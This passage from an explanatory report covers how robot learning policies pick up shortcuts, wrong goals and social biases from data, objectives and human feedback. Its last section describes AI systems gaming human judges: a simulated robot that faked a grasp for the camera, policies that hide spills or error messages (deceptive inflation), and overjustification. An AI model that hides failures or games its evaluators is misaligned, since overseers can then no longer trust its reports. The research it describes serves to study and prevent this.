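The researchers fine-tuned π0 on these recordings and then switched the cameras, for example by asking for the snack bag with images from the left camera. They tested each new combination ten times and measured the success rate and the shortcut degree. To measure the shortcut degree, people watched the videos and scored each attempt 1 if the robot clearly did the task paired with that camera in the recordings, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction, even unsuccessfully. Using both measures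 distinguishes a robot that goes for the wrong bag from one that goes for the right bag and drops it.

| Training data | Shortcut degree | Success on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| With a third object filmed from both viewpoints | 0 | 0.75 |
| With synthetic images from the other viewpoint | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Xing and colleagues call the third object a bridge. Its task was the same whichever camera filmed it, so the robot could no longer rely on the viewpoint alone to determine what to do. The robot became much better at handling the tissue bag seen from the right and the snack bag seen from the left, although neither combination had been recorded.

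The shortcut disappeared even though much of the correlation remained. If the three objects had equal numbers of recordings, the normalized figure would have fallen only from 1 to about 0.52. The figure is a useful warning sign for a dataset but a poor predictor of how often a robot will take the shortcut.

The team made the synthetic images with a model that redraws a picture from a different angle, converting each camera's recordings to the other's viewpoint. This takes less work than collecting new demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 11 of 20 trials with the synthetic images and 15 of 20 with new demonstrations, a difference that could be due to chance. Both results are well above the original 4.

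A related repair swaps the objects in the recorded images. In another test, one camera always filmed a banana with a yellow tablecloth, and the other always filmed a watermelon with no cloth. Software cut each fruit out of its pictures and pasted in the other. The shortcut degree fell from 0.8 to 0.25 on the real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in a simulated version with different tasks. Xing and colleagues haven't tried either kind of editing on a dataset as large as OXE, where the amount of computing needed and flaws in the edited images could be serious problems.

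### When more viewpoints make things worse

More variety can also strengthen a shortcut. In a simulated experiment with ten tasks, Xing and colleagues first used two viewpoints, each shared by a group of tasks, and then ten, one for each task. With ten viewpoints, the success rate of MiniVLA, a small VLA, on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

The formula explains why, if applied correctly. With two viewpoints and five tasks for each, the viewpoint narrows ten tasks to five, and the normalized figure is 0.46. With ten viewpoints, each tied to one task, the viewpoint identifies the task exactly and the figure is 1. The expression 4/(C + 4) doesn't apply to this second case because it requires the factors to vary independently within each half of the data, and here they didn't vary independently at all. Counting five viewpoints and five tasks in each half would give C = 9.3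 and a misleadingly low figure of 0.30.

This can easily happen by accident. In one OXE dataset, from a Berkeley laboratory, people moved around in the background, and the changes they caused coincided with changes of task. In another, from Carnegie Mellon, the scene and the task changed together. In a third, the lighting changed occasionally, but this variation was harmless because it didn't follow the task.

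A team recording handovers could make the same mistake with a schedule that looks sensible, such as mugs in the kitchen on Monday and medicine bottles in the bedroom on Tuesday. Each new room would make the dataset more varied, but the object could then be predicted from the room alone.

### Robots that do a familiar task instead

A robot that relies on such cues may seem to follow instructions until someone asks for something unusual. In *LangForce* (2026), a VLA trained without instructions succeeded on 44.6% of attempts at 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model trained with them. The test scenes looked so much like the training scenes that the task could usually be identified from the image alone.

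Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, tested this in LIBERO, the simulated benchmark on which LIBERO-Plus is based. They asked models to do tasks that were possible in a familiar scene but that the models had not learned there. π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the task it had learned in that scene in 60.9%. OpenVLA-OFT completed the requested task in 0.4% of attempts and the learned one in 78.6%. Both models succeed about 97% of the time on the standard tasks.

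Fang and colleagues attribute this to vision overriding language. Each scene in the fine-tuning data comes with only one or a few tasks, so a model can largely infer the task from the image, and the instruction adds little. Two further tests support this explanation. π0.5 still succeeded on 51.7% of the standard tasks when the instruction was left blank. When the researchers removed the object that the models had learned to handle in a scene, average success on the new requests rose from 20% to 40%.

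Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, explain similar failures differently. They argue that the instruction does affect the robot, but that it triggers a whole memorised behaviour, which the robot then adjusts using what it sees. They changed the wording or the scene in 381 trials with π0.5 and compared what the robot did with the tasks it had learned. In 69% of the trials it followed a familiar behaviour, usually the original task but sometimes a different one or a mixture. In 27% it did what the new situation required, or came close, and in only 4% were its movements incoherent.

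The robot could still see well enough to aim. In nine trials, the researchers swapped two objects and also moved the one now in the familiar place. Each time, the robot adjusted its reach to find the moved object, even though the instruction named a different object.

Many of these failures fit both explanations. When each scene is paired with one task and one instruction, a robot that returns to the old place could be relying on either the picture or the words. One part of LIBERO is more informative because its ten tasks share a single scene, so the robot can't tell from the picture which one to do. Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded only 10.2% of the time there when the instruction was blank. When Chen, Hou and colleagues changed the instruction in that scene, the robot often carried out a different one of its training tasks. Language must have influenced that choice, because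 the starting scene was the same.

They also replaced the internal information that guides π0.5's movements with information computed from another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of the 200 controls. The replacement included visual information, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of words. In a narrower test, they kept the picture fixed and swapped in only the part computed from a different instruction. The predicted movement shifted towards the expert's movement for the task in that instruction.

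The evidence fits a simpler rule, in which the model relies on whatever identified the task during training. It relies on the image if each scene had its own task, and on the wording of the instruction if many tasks shared a scene. So vision probably doesn't override language everywhere. Chen, Hou and colleagues present their account as complementing the other account.

The difference matters for repairs. Fang and colleagues strengthen the instruction's influence while the robot runs. They compute the next movement with and without the instruction and exaggerate the difference:

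movement = without + ω × (with − without)

π0.5's success rate on the new requests rose from 13.2% to 21.7% with ω = 1.5 and a separately trained model that supplied the movement without the instruction. Strengthening the instruction's influence helps if the instruction steers the robot toward the right behaviour too weakly, but could make the error worse if it triggers the wrong memorised behaviour.

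The backbone also affects how easily these shortcuts form. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found large differences between backbones and described a training method that often eliminated visual shortcuts without new demonstrations. Imitation learning has a related problem called causal confusion, and reward models can also learn shortcuts.

### What a collector should do

The most useful step is to vary the factors independently, which doesn't require recording every combination. Moving a robot to another room takes hours, while changing the object on the table takes seconds. If a team records every task in each room, in random order, room and task are no longer correlated, and the robot doesn't have to move any more often. Recording every task with each operator and at each camera height removes those correlations too.

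If a model ignores instructions because it relies on the images instead, the demonstrations need to pair the same scene with several instructions. If it has linked the words to fixed movements, they need to pair the same instruction with several layouts that require different movements. A team can't easily tell in advance which problem it will have, so it should record both kinds of variation.

Chen, Hou and colleagues tested the effect of varying the layout on a real robot arm, using 400 demonstrations each time. With all 400 in one layout, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. With the 400 spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30, and in 35 when training also processed matching demonstrations from different layouts together. Because the number of demonstrations stayed the same, extra data can't explain the improvement. It could explain the result of Xing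 and colleagues' bridge experiment, which added demonstrations.

The robot has to be able to see the change in layout. In an early attempt in simulation, Chen, Hou and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the correct movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24%. Varying one feature of the training data also helps mainly with that feature. Their improved model coped better with new destinations, but it still picked up a bowl when the instruction named another object, because every instruction in that part of its training had mentioned a bowl.

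Bridging recordings are an easy way to repair an existing dataset. The collector looks for subsets that share no objects, viewpoints or instructions, and records something new under the conditions of both. Even a few demonstrations of a neglected task can help. Fang and colleagues report that π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 real-world trials on four alternative tasks when it had 20 demonstrations of the main task in each scene and none of the alternatives. It succeeded in 8 trials with one demonstration of each alternative, and in 22 with two. If nobody can return to the original setting, the collector can use synthetic viewpoints and swapped objects instead.

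Before training, the team can calculate the normalized mutual information between the task and every factor in its recording log, such as room, camera, operator and time of day. Small datasets show some correlation by chance, so the team should repeat the calculation with the task labels shuffled and look for factors that score clearly higher with the real labels. This check can't detect correlations with factors missing from the log.

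The log should also record who and what is missing. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), a set of design principles for humanoid robots, recommends documenting the populations represented in both training and evaluation data. The *Social Human Robot Embodied Conversation (SHREC) Dataset* (2025) partly does this, stating that its participants are mostly American and include too few older adults. For a handover robot, the log should cover the posture, reach and grip of the people receiving objects, the types of home, and any footage that privacy or quality filters removed.

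The team should also list the factors it deliberately kept fixed. Xing and colleagues advise fixing factors that are hard to vary or unimportant for the robot's purpose, and concentrating on varying the rest. If the camera height is fixed, the model can't use it to identify the task, but buyers need to know that other heights are untested.

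## Choosing the training objective: how a policy learns the wrong goal

Even well-planned demonstrations usually fit more than one rule for how to act. The training objective, the formula that turns the policy's performance on the training data into a single number, partly determines which rule the policy learns. Most objectives are averages, so they give rare cases little weight. They also give the same score to two rules that fit the data equally well, even if one of them fails in a real home. The resulting errors are usually task biases. They become social biases when the rare cases are a group of people, or when the learned rule depends on something that differs between groups.

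### A compromise between two positions

Suppose 95% of the people in the handover recordings want the mug 20 cm to the right of the robot's centre line and 5% want it 20 cm to the left, perhaps because they can only use the other hand. (The handover figures in this section are invented too.) The policy outputs one position, x cm to the right, and training minimises the average squared error:

0.95 × (x − 20)² + 0.05 × (x + 20)²

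The loss is lowest at the mean of the recorded positions, 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 20 = 18 cm. The robot misses the majority's position by 2 cm and the minority's by 38 cm. More recordings with the same mix of people would still give 18 cm, so the error is a bias, even though every demonstration was correct.

Minimising the average absolute error instead gives the median, 20 cm, which is exactly right for the majority and 40 cm off for the minority. OpenVLA-OFT can use this objective.

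Other policies sample a movement instead of computing a single best one. π0 does this with flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement step by step. *MARS Policy* (2026) explains that different starting noise can lead to different movements, so the policy doesn't have to average them. A policy that learned the recorded distribution exactly would offer the mug on the right 95% of the time and on the left 5%.

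A policy can keep both options by placing the mug on the right 95% of the time and on the left 5% of the time, matching the shares of people who need each side. But without information about the recipient, the robot chooses at random with the same odds for everyone, so people who need the mug on the left get it there only 5% of the time. Overall success is 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, which is lower than the 95% for a robot that always places the mug on the right.

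Average success rates can't show who gets the mug. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that OpenVLA-OFT had similar average success on the LIBERO benchmark whether it was trained to minimise absolute error or to sample its movements. *Much Ado About Noising* (2025) questions how far sampling policies learn several distinct actions on popular benchmarks, so a team should check that the trained policy can still produce the rare option.

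### When two rules fit equally well

The robot needs some way to tell the two kinds of recipient apart. If the camera shows which hand a person is holding out, a policy can use this to bring the error to zero, so training favours using it. But if everyone who wanted the mug on the left happened to come on the same afternoon, when there was a green cloth on the table, the rule "go left if the cloth is green" also brings the error to zero.

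*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes the general problem that two versions of a network can both do well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which version training produces depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, such as its random starting values.

Camera-angle shortcuts arise this way. But some misleading features come from the behaviour of whoever controls the robot, and these are harder to remove by rearranging the room.

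### Causal confusion in imitation

A network can learn to drive a car by imitating recordings of a person. If the camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, the light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network can learn to brake when the light is on. When the network is driving, the light comes on only after the car brakes, so a network that brakes only when the light is on will never brake. A network trained without the dashboard in view has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives better.

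This example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which defines the problem as a policy failing because it has misidentified the causes of the expert's actions. The telltale sign is that the policy performs worse when given more input.

The handover robot could fail in the same way if its input includes its last gripper command. Suppose a handover lasts 100 steps and the gripper changes from closed to open once. The rule "repeat the last command" is right on 99 steps, but a robot that follows it never lets go of the mug.

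De Haan and colleagues tested the effect on five simulated control tasks, including the video game Pong. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but also showed one group the expert's previous action. In the games, this appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Every network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings held back from training. When the networks took control, those with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to match the others or never matched them. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the expert's actions better than the other network but played worse.

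They also cite other researchers' earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Giving the network the car's past positions improved its predictions on held-out data. But with this history, the car covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and averaged 6.5 collisions instead of 3.4, though collision counts varied widely. A team that chose between the two networks by prediction error would have picked the one that drove worse.

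De Haan and colleagues propose to fix this by experiment. With n separate inputs, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network to act with any subset of its inputs, run it with different subsets, and use the total reward from each attempt to work out which inputs matter. This took tens of attempts on the two simplest tasks. A variant that asked an expert what to do in selected situations also worked on those tasks, but not in the video games.

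The method needs inputs that each represent one thing, and camera images don't provide them. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) builds a related search into a robot policy. The policy's image encoder outputs 153,600 numbers, too many to try every subset. This version beat its baseline, but the paper leaves real-world tasks to future work. *GABRIL* (2025) avoids the search by using records of where people looked to guide the network's attention.

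### What later work changed

More recent experiments suggest that causal confusion is less severe in modern policies, but better training formulas alone don't eliminate it. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which the robot has to remember what it has done. In one simulated task, it enters the seven-digit code 1112134 on buttons that change places each time, so it must know how many digits it has already entered.

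Predicting longer chunks of movement helped. The researchers measured how accurately the number of buttons pressed could be predicted from the policy's internal features, first on expert recordings and then on the robot's own attempts. The error grew 7.2-fold from the recordings to the attempts when the policy predicted 10 steps at a time, and 2.9-fold when it predicted 50. That makes sense, because repeating the last command works for the next step but fails over a chunk in which the command changes.

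They then tried to fix this by adding a term to the objective that rewarded the network for encoding the correct number of buttons pressed. The network became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18% and the success rate fell from 56% to 19%.

Sobol Mark and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is coverage. Experts rarely make mistakes, so the recordings contain few histories like those a fumbling robot produces. The researchers' method shows the policy only a few key moments, such as each button press, which makes different histories look more alike. Across four tasks on real robots, the method's success rate was 70% higher than the best alternative's.

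A version of the problem can also arise when people correct a finished policy. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, leave a VLA unchanged and train a small add-on from moments when an operator takes over. The add-on learns the difference between the two actions:

correction = operator's action − VLA's action

It seems natural to show the add-on the VLA's action. But then it can cancel that action exactly, which leaves it to learn the operator's whole action from scratch, using a handful of examples. Guo and colleagues prove that the two learning problems are equivalent. (The proof covers the plain objective. The one they actually use also penalises large corrections, so the equivalence is only approximate there.)

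In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, π0.5 alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. It succeeded 95% of the time with an add-on that received only the size of π0.5's intended movement, and 40% with one that received the full action. These percentages are consistent with 40 attempts per version, which is enough to show that the extra input did harm, but too few to be sure that the second add-on was worse than none. Guo and colleagues call this family of problems "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

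### The right reward and the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning instead scores what the policy achieves, so a robot that never lets go of the mug earns no reward. But a policy can earn the full reward in training while learning a different goal that merely coincided with the intended one.

The best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and rewarded it only for getting the coin. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent still avoided the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

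Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal. Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any kind of learning, including imitation. Under their definition, the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The system doesn't have to represent a goal internally.

In one example, a simulated agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training, it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following, even though it was losing reward and its inputs included the reward. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and earned about zero, which was still better than its result from skilfully following the wrong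 partner.

A success rate can hide this kind of failure by looking like partial understanding. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication paper named after the game, reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59% of levels and a baseline agent got it in 55.5%. The small gap could come from the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

It is hard to predict which wrong goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. But in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that 108 maze agents usually relied more on shape. In their experiments, goals from a first round of training also influenced behaviour after a second round with a different target.

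All these experiments supplied the true reward throughout training. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that this separates these experiments from cases where a learned reward is itself wrong.

### How many telling cases training needs

A policy can keep the wrong goal because situations that would expose it are rare in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which this can happen. Let α be the share of training situations in which the intended and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, and let ε be how far the average reward may fall short of the best possible when training stops. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and α is no larger than ε, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can be good enough for training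 to stop.

In the handover example, α is 0.05. If the reward for a correct handover is 1, a perfect robot averages 1 and a robot that always goes right averages 0.95. Training that stops within 0.05 of the optimum can therefore produce the robot that always goes right. The theorem shows only that this is possible, so finding the threshold in practice requires experiments.

Those experiments gave different thresholds. In two of the three simulated mazes, ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10% of the situations distinguished it from the intended one. In the third, 1% was enough for training to learn the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels greatly reduced the problem. A team can't take any of these figures as a safe minimum for a kitchen robot.

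### Evidence from robot policies

The clearest demonstrations are still in games and mazes. In *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) ran one of the closest tests for robots, instructing a simulated arm to grasp one of five objects. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on demonstrations in which each object appeared in three of five regions of the table, then tested it with each object in the other two.

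| Result over 100 attempts | Familiar object and region | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Held the named object at the end | 44% | 0% |
| Grasped any object | 57% | 31% |
| Arm ended within 5 cm of the named object | 100% | 2% |

The arm could still grasp things, but it no longer went to the right one. It may have reached for the region where the named object used to be and taken whatever was there, which would be goal misgeneralization in Shah and colleagues' sense. The measurements can't confirm this because they don't show which object it took. The arm also lost some skill, since grasps of any kind fell by almost half.

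More data of the same kind didn't solve the wider problem. With objects placed anywhere on the table, SmolVLA succeeded in only 2% of attempts, and increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 100,000 didn't meaningfully improve that rate. Emukpere and colleagues found small gains for the larger π0.5, but its success rate stayed low.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found more specific wrong rules. In one case, the word "red" in an instruction triggered a learned downward movement, regardless of the scene. In another, the policy took the object at the top and ignored the colour in the instruction.

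### Giving rare cases more weight

The most direct way to change an average is to reweight it. The earlier change improved the fit by 0.01 on the 98% of recordings with standing recipients and worsened it by 0.4 on the rest, so the ordinary average goes up by 0.0018. If each group counts for half, the average goes down by 0.195, and training doesn't make the change. But weighting can't help a group with no recordings, and somebody has to label which group each recording belongs to.

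Weighting also doesn't add missing information. If the policy still can't tell who wants the mug on which side, equal weights move its answer from 18 cm to 0. The robot then treats everyone equally, but it holds the mug 20 cm from each person's preferred place.

A related objective, minimax regret, finds the neglected cases without group labels. Regret is the difference between the best reward possible in a situation and the reward the policy gets. The method searches for the situations where regret is highest and trains the policy on them. A robot that always goes right has a regret of 0 with most people and 1 with the rest, so training would concentrate on the people it fails.

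Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the optimum of this objective also comes close to the best possible reward under the intended goal, however common the telling situations become after training. In one maze, ordinary training worked only when telling situations made up about 10% of the training data, while all their regret-based methods worked with 1%. The practical methods are less reliable than the theory because they have to estimate the best possible reward. In the most complex maze, a poor estimate made one of them do worse than ordinary training. The methods also need a correct reward in the rare situations and a way to produce those situations during training, which is easier in a simulator than in people's homes.

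### Penalising unequal treatment

A fairness penalty puts the gap between groups into the objective, for example

score = average success − λ × gap between groups

where λ sets how much the gap matters. Take the earlier robot that succeeds 94% of the time with standing people and 58% with wheelchair users, and suppose wheelchair users make up 5% of recipients. With λ = 1, its score is 0.922 − 0.36 = 0.562. A robot that succeeds 58% of the time with everybody scores 0.58. If training can't find a way to serve wheelchair users better, it can raise the score by serving everyone else worse.

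In *Fairness-Sensitive Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Reducing Bias in Robotic Assistance* (2023), Zhu, Hu and colleagues tried a fairness-based reward on a simulated restaurant robot. The policy received each customer's race, gender, age, skin colour and disability status as inputs. The researchers measured how often the robot failed to respond, responded from an unsuitable distance, responded late or came dangerously close. For each type of failure, the bias score was the difference between one group's failure rate and everyone else's, averaged over groups.

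They also trained a detector to recognise biased behaviour, using data simulated from the answers of 24 volunteers. During training, the robot's reward rose as the gaps shrank, and the researchers halved it whenever the detector found bias. They tested this with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and PPO.

| Bias score (lower is better) | REINFORCE, no detector | REINFORCE, detector | PPO, no detector | PPO, detector |
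|---|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 0.076 | 0.046 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Unsuitable distance | 0.172 | 0.100 | 0.209 | 0.181 |
| Late response | 0.090 | 0.034 | 0.100 | 0.059 |
| Dangerously close | 0.079 | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Average | 0.104 | 0.082 | 0.093 | 0.066 |

The average across the four kinds of bias fell by about 21% with REINFORCE and 29% with PPO. (The paper's text gives "more than 22%" for both.) But with REINFORCE, the gap in dangerous closeness nearly doubled. Zhu and colleagues put this kind of bias in the class with the highest penalties because it can injure people, but they weighted all four kinds equally in the experiment, and improvements in the other three outweighed the increase.

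The study mainly shows that the method can work in a simple simulation. The simulated data left out sexism, so the analysis doesn't cover it. The published reward also measures only gaps between groups, so a robot that ignored every customer would get the maximum reward. Anyone using a fairness penalty should keep a separate reward for doing the job, set a limit for each dangerous failure, and report every group's success rate alongside the gap.

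### Why deleting a protected attribute fails

A seemingly simpler option is to remove personal characteristics from the robot's training data. Suppose the handover recordings include a field for whether the recipient is over 75, and the operators moved more hesitantly with older people. The team deletes the field so that the robot won't learn to hesitate.

Deleting the age field doesn't remove the clues to age in the camera images. Suppose 10% of recipients are over 75, so the odds that a given recipient is over 75 are 1 to 9. A walking stick is visible with 60% of the older people and 2% of the others, so seeing one multiplies the odds by 30. Grey hair is visible on 90% of the older people and 10% of the others, so it multiplies the odds by 9. If the two clues are independent within each age group, the odds for a grey-haired person with a stick are 30 to 1, or about 97%. The recorded actions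 still include the operators' hesitation, and a network that uses sticks and hair predicts that hesitation better. The training objective therefore favours using these clues, just as it would have favoured using the deleted field.

Londoño and colleagues list such redundant encodings, where several inputs carry the same information, as one way a model comes to link its actions to a protected attribute. They add that most robot-learning systems never receive the attribute explicitly and work from raw sensor data. A VLA therefore usually has no separate field for the attribute that could be deleted.

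Removing an input can still be right when it is a true nuisance, as with the brake light, but even then it isn't always safe. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) finds that when an input measures something important but does so unreliably, both keeping it and dropping it can leave a policy biased when conditions change. Covering the dashboard works because the driver doesn't need the light and the view of the road doesn't reveal it. Neither condition holds for a wheelchair, because the robot has to take it into account to hold the mug at the right height, and the camera can see it.

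## Collecting human feedback: how judgments of robot behaviour become biased

People's judgments of a robot become training data, so the robot can learn their systematic errors. Most of these errors are task biases, such as approving a handover because the camera didn't show the spill. They become social biases when the judges don't include people with different needs, or when some people find it harder than others to give feedback.

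### Forms of feedback and the collector's choices

Robot builders mostly use five forms of feedback. Each depends on an assumption about what the person's response means, and bias often enters through that assumption.

| Form | What the person does | What training usually assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Watches two attempts and picks one | The chosen attempt is better |
| Rating | Scores an attempt, or marks moments as good or bad | A higher score means better behaviour |
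| Correction | Pushes the moving arm onto another path | The new path is better, and an arm left alone was doing fine |
| Takeover | Takes control until the trouble is over | The person's actions are good, and the robot's last few were bad |
| Success mark | Says whether the attempt achieved the task | The person could tell |

In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık also describes rankings, comments in ordinary language and an interface on which people show how much better one attempt is than another. He points out that choosing between two attempts is easy but provides little information, so a robot needs many such choices.

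Whoever collects the feedback decides who judges the robot, what the judges see and what they are asked, and each of these choices can bias the judgments. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) adds that the judges' condition when they answer, such as how tired they are, can also affect their feedback.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) popularised the use of comparisons in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences, then showed them hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips. Each clip lasted one or two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. Clip length limits what people can judge, so a clip that short of a robot handing over a mug wouldn't show the mug slipping four seconds later.

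The contractors could also say that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them. Christiano and colleagues left the pairs that contractors couldn't compare out of the training data. This is sensible, but if a wheelchair often blocks the camera's view of the hand, it would remove many handovers to wheelchair users. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which accounts for random errors but not for bias.

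Language-model companies have published some figures on who their judges are. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) reports that about half of OpenAI's evaluators were Filipino or Bangladeshi, that about half were 25 to 34 years old, and that OpenAI had selected evaluators for agreeing with its researchers. Robot studies sometimes restrict who can take part for practical reasons. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025), participants had to be able to stand beside a robot arm for up to an hour, which excluded most wheelchair users. A company that recruited its judges this way would learn little about how a robot should hand a mug to someone seated.

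### When the judge can't see what happened

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human comparisons to train a simulated robot to grasp an object. The robot instead learned to hold its gripper in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that people could judge depth (OpenAI, *Learning from human preferences*, 2017).

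The post gives one example and no failure rate, so it is evidence that this can happen but doesn't establish how often. It can happen without any intention to deceive, because training doesn't favour a real grasp over a gripper placed in front of the object if both win equally many comparisons. More judges wouldn't have helped, because they would all have watched the same flat picture.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what training does in such cases. Let G be the true total reward of an attempt, and let G_obs be the reward a judge expects it to have after seeing only the video. They assume that the same attempt always produces the same video and that judges choose between attempts according to the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to G_obs. With unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF recovers G_obs (up to a constant) instead of G and trains the policy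 to maximise it, so the policy learns to do what looks good to the judge.

A judge can be wrong about an attempt in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues compare the policy that looks best to a judge with the policy that is actually best. The policy that looks best shows deceptive inflation if, on average, the judge overestimates it more than the best policy and it also looks better to the judge. It shows overjustification if, on average, the judge underestimates it less but it earns less true reward, because it gives up too much to make its good work visible. They prove that if the policy that looks best is not truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy does not look best, then the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

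The handover robot could do either. Suppose a clean handover of tea is worth 10 and a spill 0 (all handover figures here and below are invented). The best policy works in full view of the camera and spills 10% of the time, so its average is 9, which the judges estimate correctly. Another policy turns the robot's arm so that the camera can't see the mug. It spills 30% of the time and averages 7. The judges see no spills and guess that 5% of the hidden handovers went wrong, so they estimate an average of 9.5. Training therefore favours the policy that hides the mug. The result is deceptive inflation, with average overestimation rising from 0 to 2.85, because the judges overrate each hidden spill by 9.5 and 30% of attempts are hidden spills.

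The outcome depends on how often the judges assume that a hidden handover ended in a spill. If they assumed this for more than 10% of hidden handovers, they would rate the open policy higher, and training would select it.

Too much suspicion among judges leads to overjustification, where the robot performs worse in order to reassure them. Suppose the best policy hands over the mug quickly and never spills, but the video is unclear and the judges assume a 20% failure rate. Its true value is 10, but they rate it 8. A second policy first stops and turns the mug towards the camera to show its grip, which only helps the judges and keeps the person waiting. The delay lowers its true value to 9, but the judges also rate it 9, so training chooses the second policy.

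Lang and colleagues tested both effects with a simulated judge and a small simulated software agent that could hide error messages or print needlessly long logs. The agent's behaviour changed where the theory predicted, except in four settings in the second example. The experiments confirm the mathematics, but they don't measure how often the problem occurs with real judges and robots.

### Better views, and models of a poor one

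The most direct fix is to give evaluators a better view. A second camera, depth markers or a scale under the mug would show what the first camera misses. Unlike a contractor watching the video, the person who received the mug also knows whether it was hot, wet or hard to grip. If a full view of every attempt is too expensive, developers could combine a few full-view judgments with many cheaper ones, an option Lang and colleagues mention.

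The team could instead model what the judges believe about the part they can't see, and correct for those beliefs. In four settings tested by Lang and colleagues, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that knew the simulated judge's beliefs found it in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. If two outcomes always produce the same video, the labels provide only an average of their values, weighted by how likely the judges think each outcome is. It may then be impossible to learn from the labels which of the two is good, even with a perfect model of the judge.

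In practice, nobody has a perfect model of what evaluators believe. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred reward, but their proof applies only when the labels leave no ambiguity about the reward.

### Mistaken beliefs about what the robot can do

A judge who sees everything in a clip can still give a label that makes the robot worse. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if a judge prefers it and training produces a slightly clumsy driver, the car may go over the edge.

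Suppose a robot handing someone a cup of tea can carry it over a laptop or take a longer route around it. The short route saves time worth 1 point, but a spill on the laptop loses 50. A judge compares a clip of each route, and neither shows a spill. If the judge thinks the robot spills once in 500 trips, the expected loss is 0.1 points, so the judge prefers the short route. If the trained robot really spills once in 20 trips, the expected loss is 2.5 points, and the longer route is better by 1.5. The judge saw both attempts correctly but underestimated how often the trained robot would spill.

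Dandekar and colleagues keep the Bradley-Terry form but assume that people compare how good the robot's actions are given what they expect it to do next, not just the reward visible in each clip. The ideal judge should therefore expect the robot to follow the best policy that training could actually produce from these comparisons, rather than to act perfectly.

They also limit the damage from a wrong belief. If a judge misjudges the long-run value of one action by δ, the trained policy falls short of the best achievable one by at most

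δ / (1 − γ)

where γ, between 0 and 1, says how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 could cost up to 20. This is a worst case, and the proof assumes noise-free labels and a policy simple enough to store as a table.

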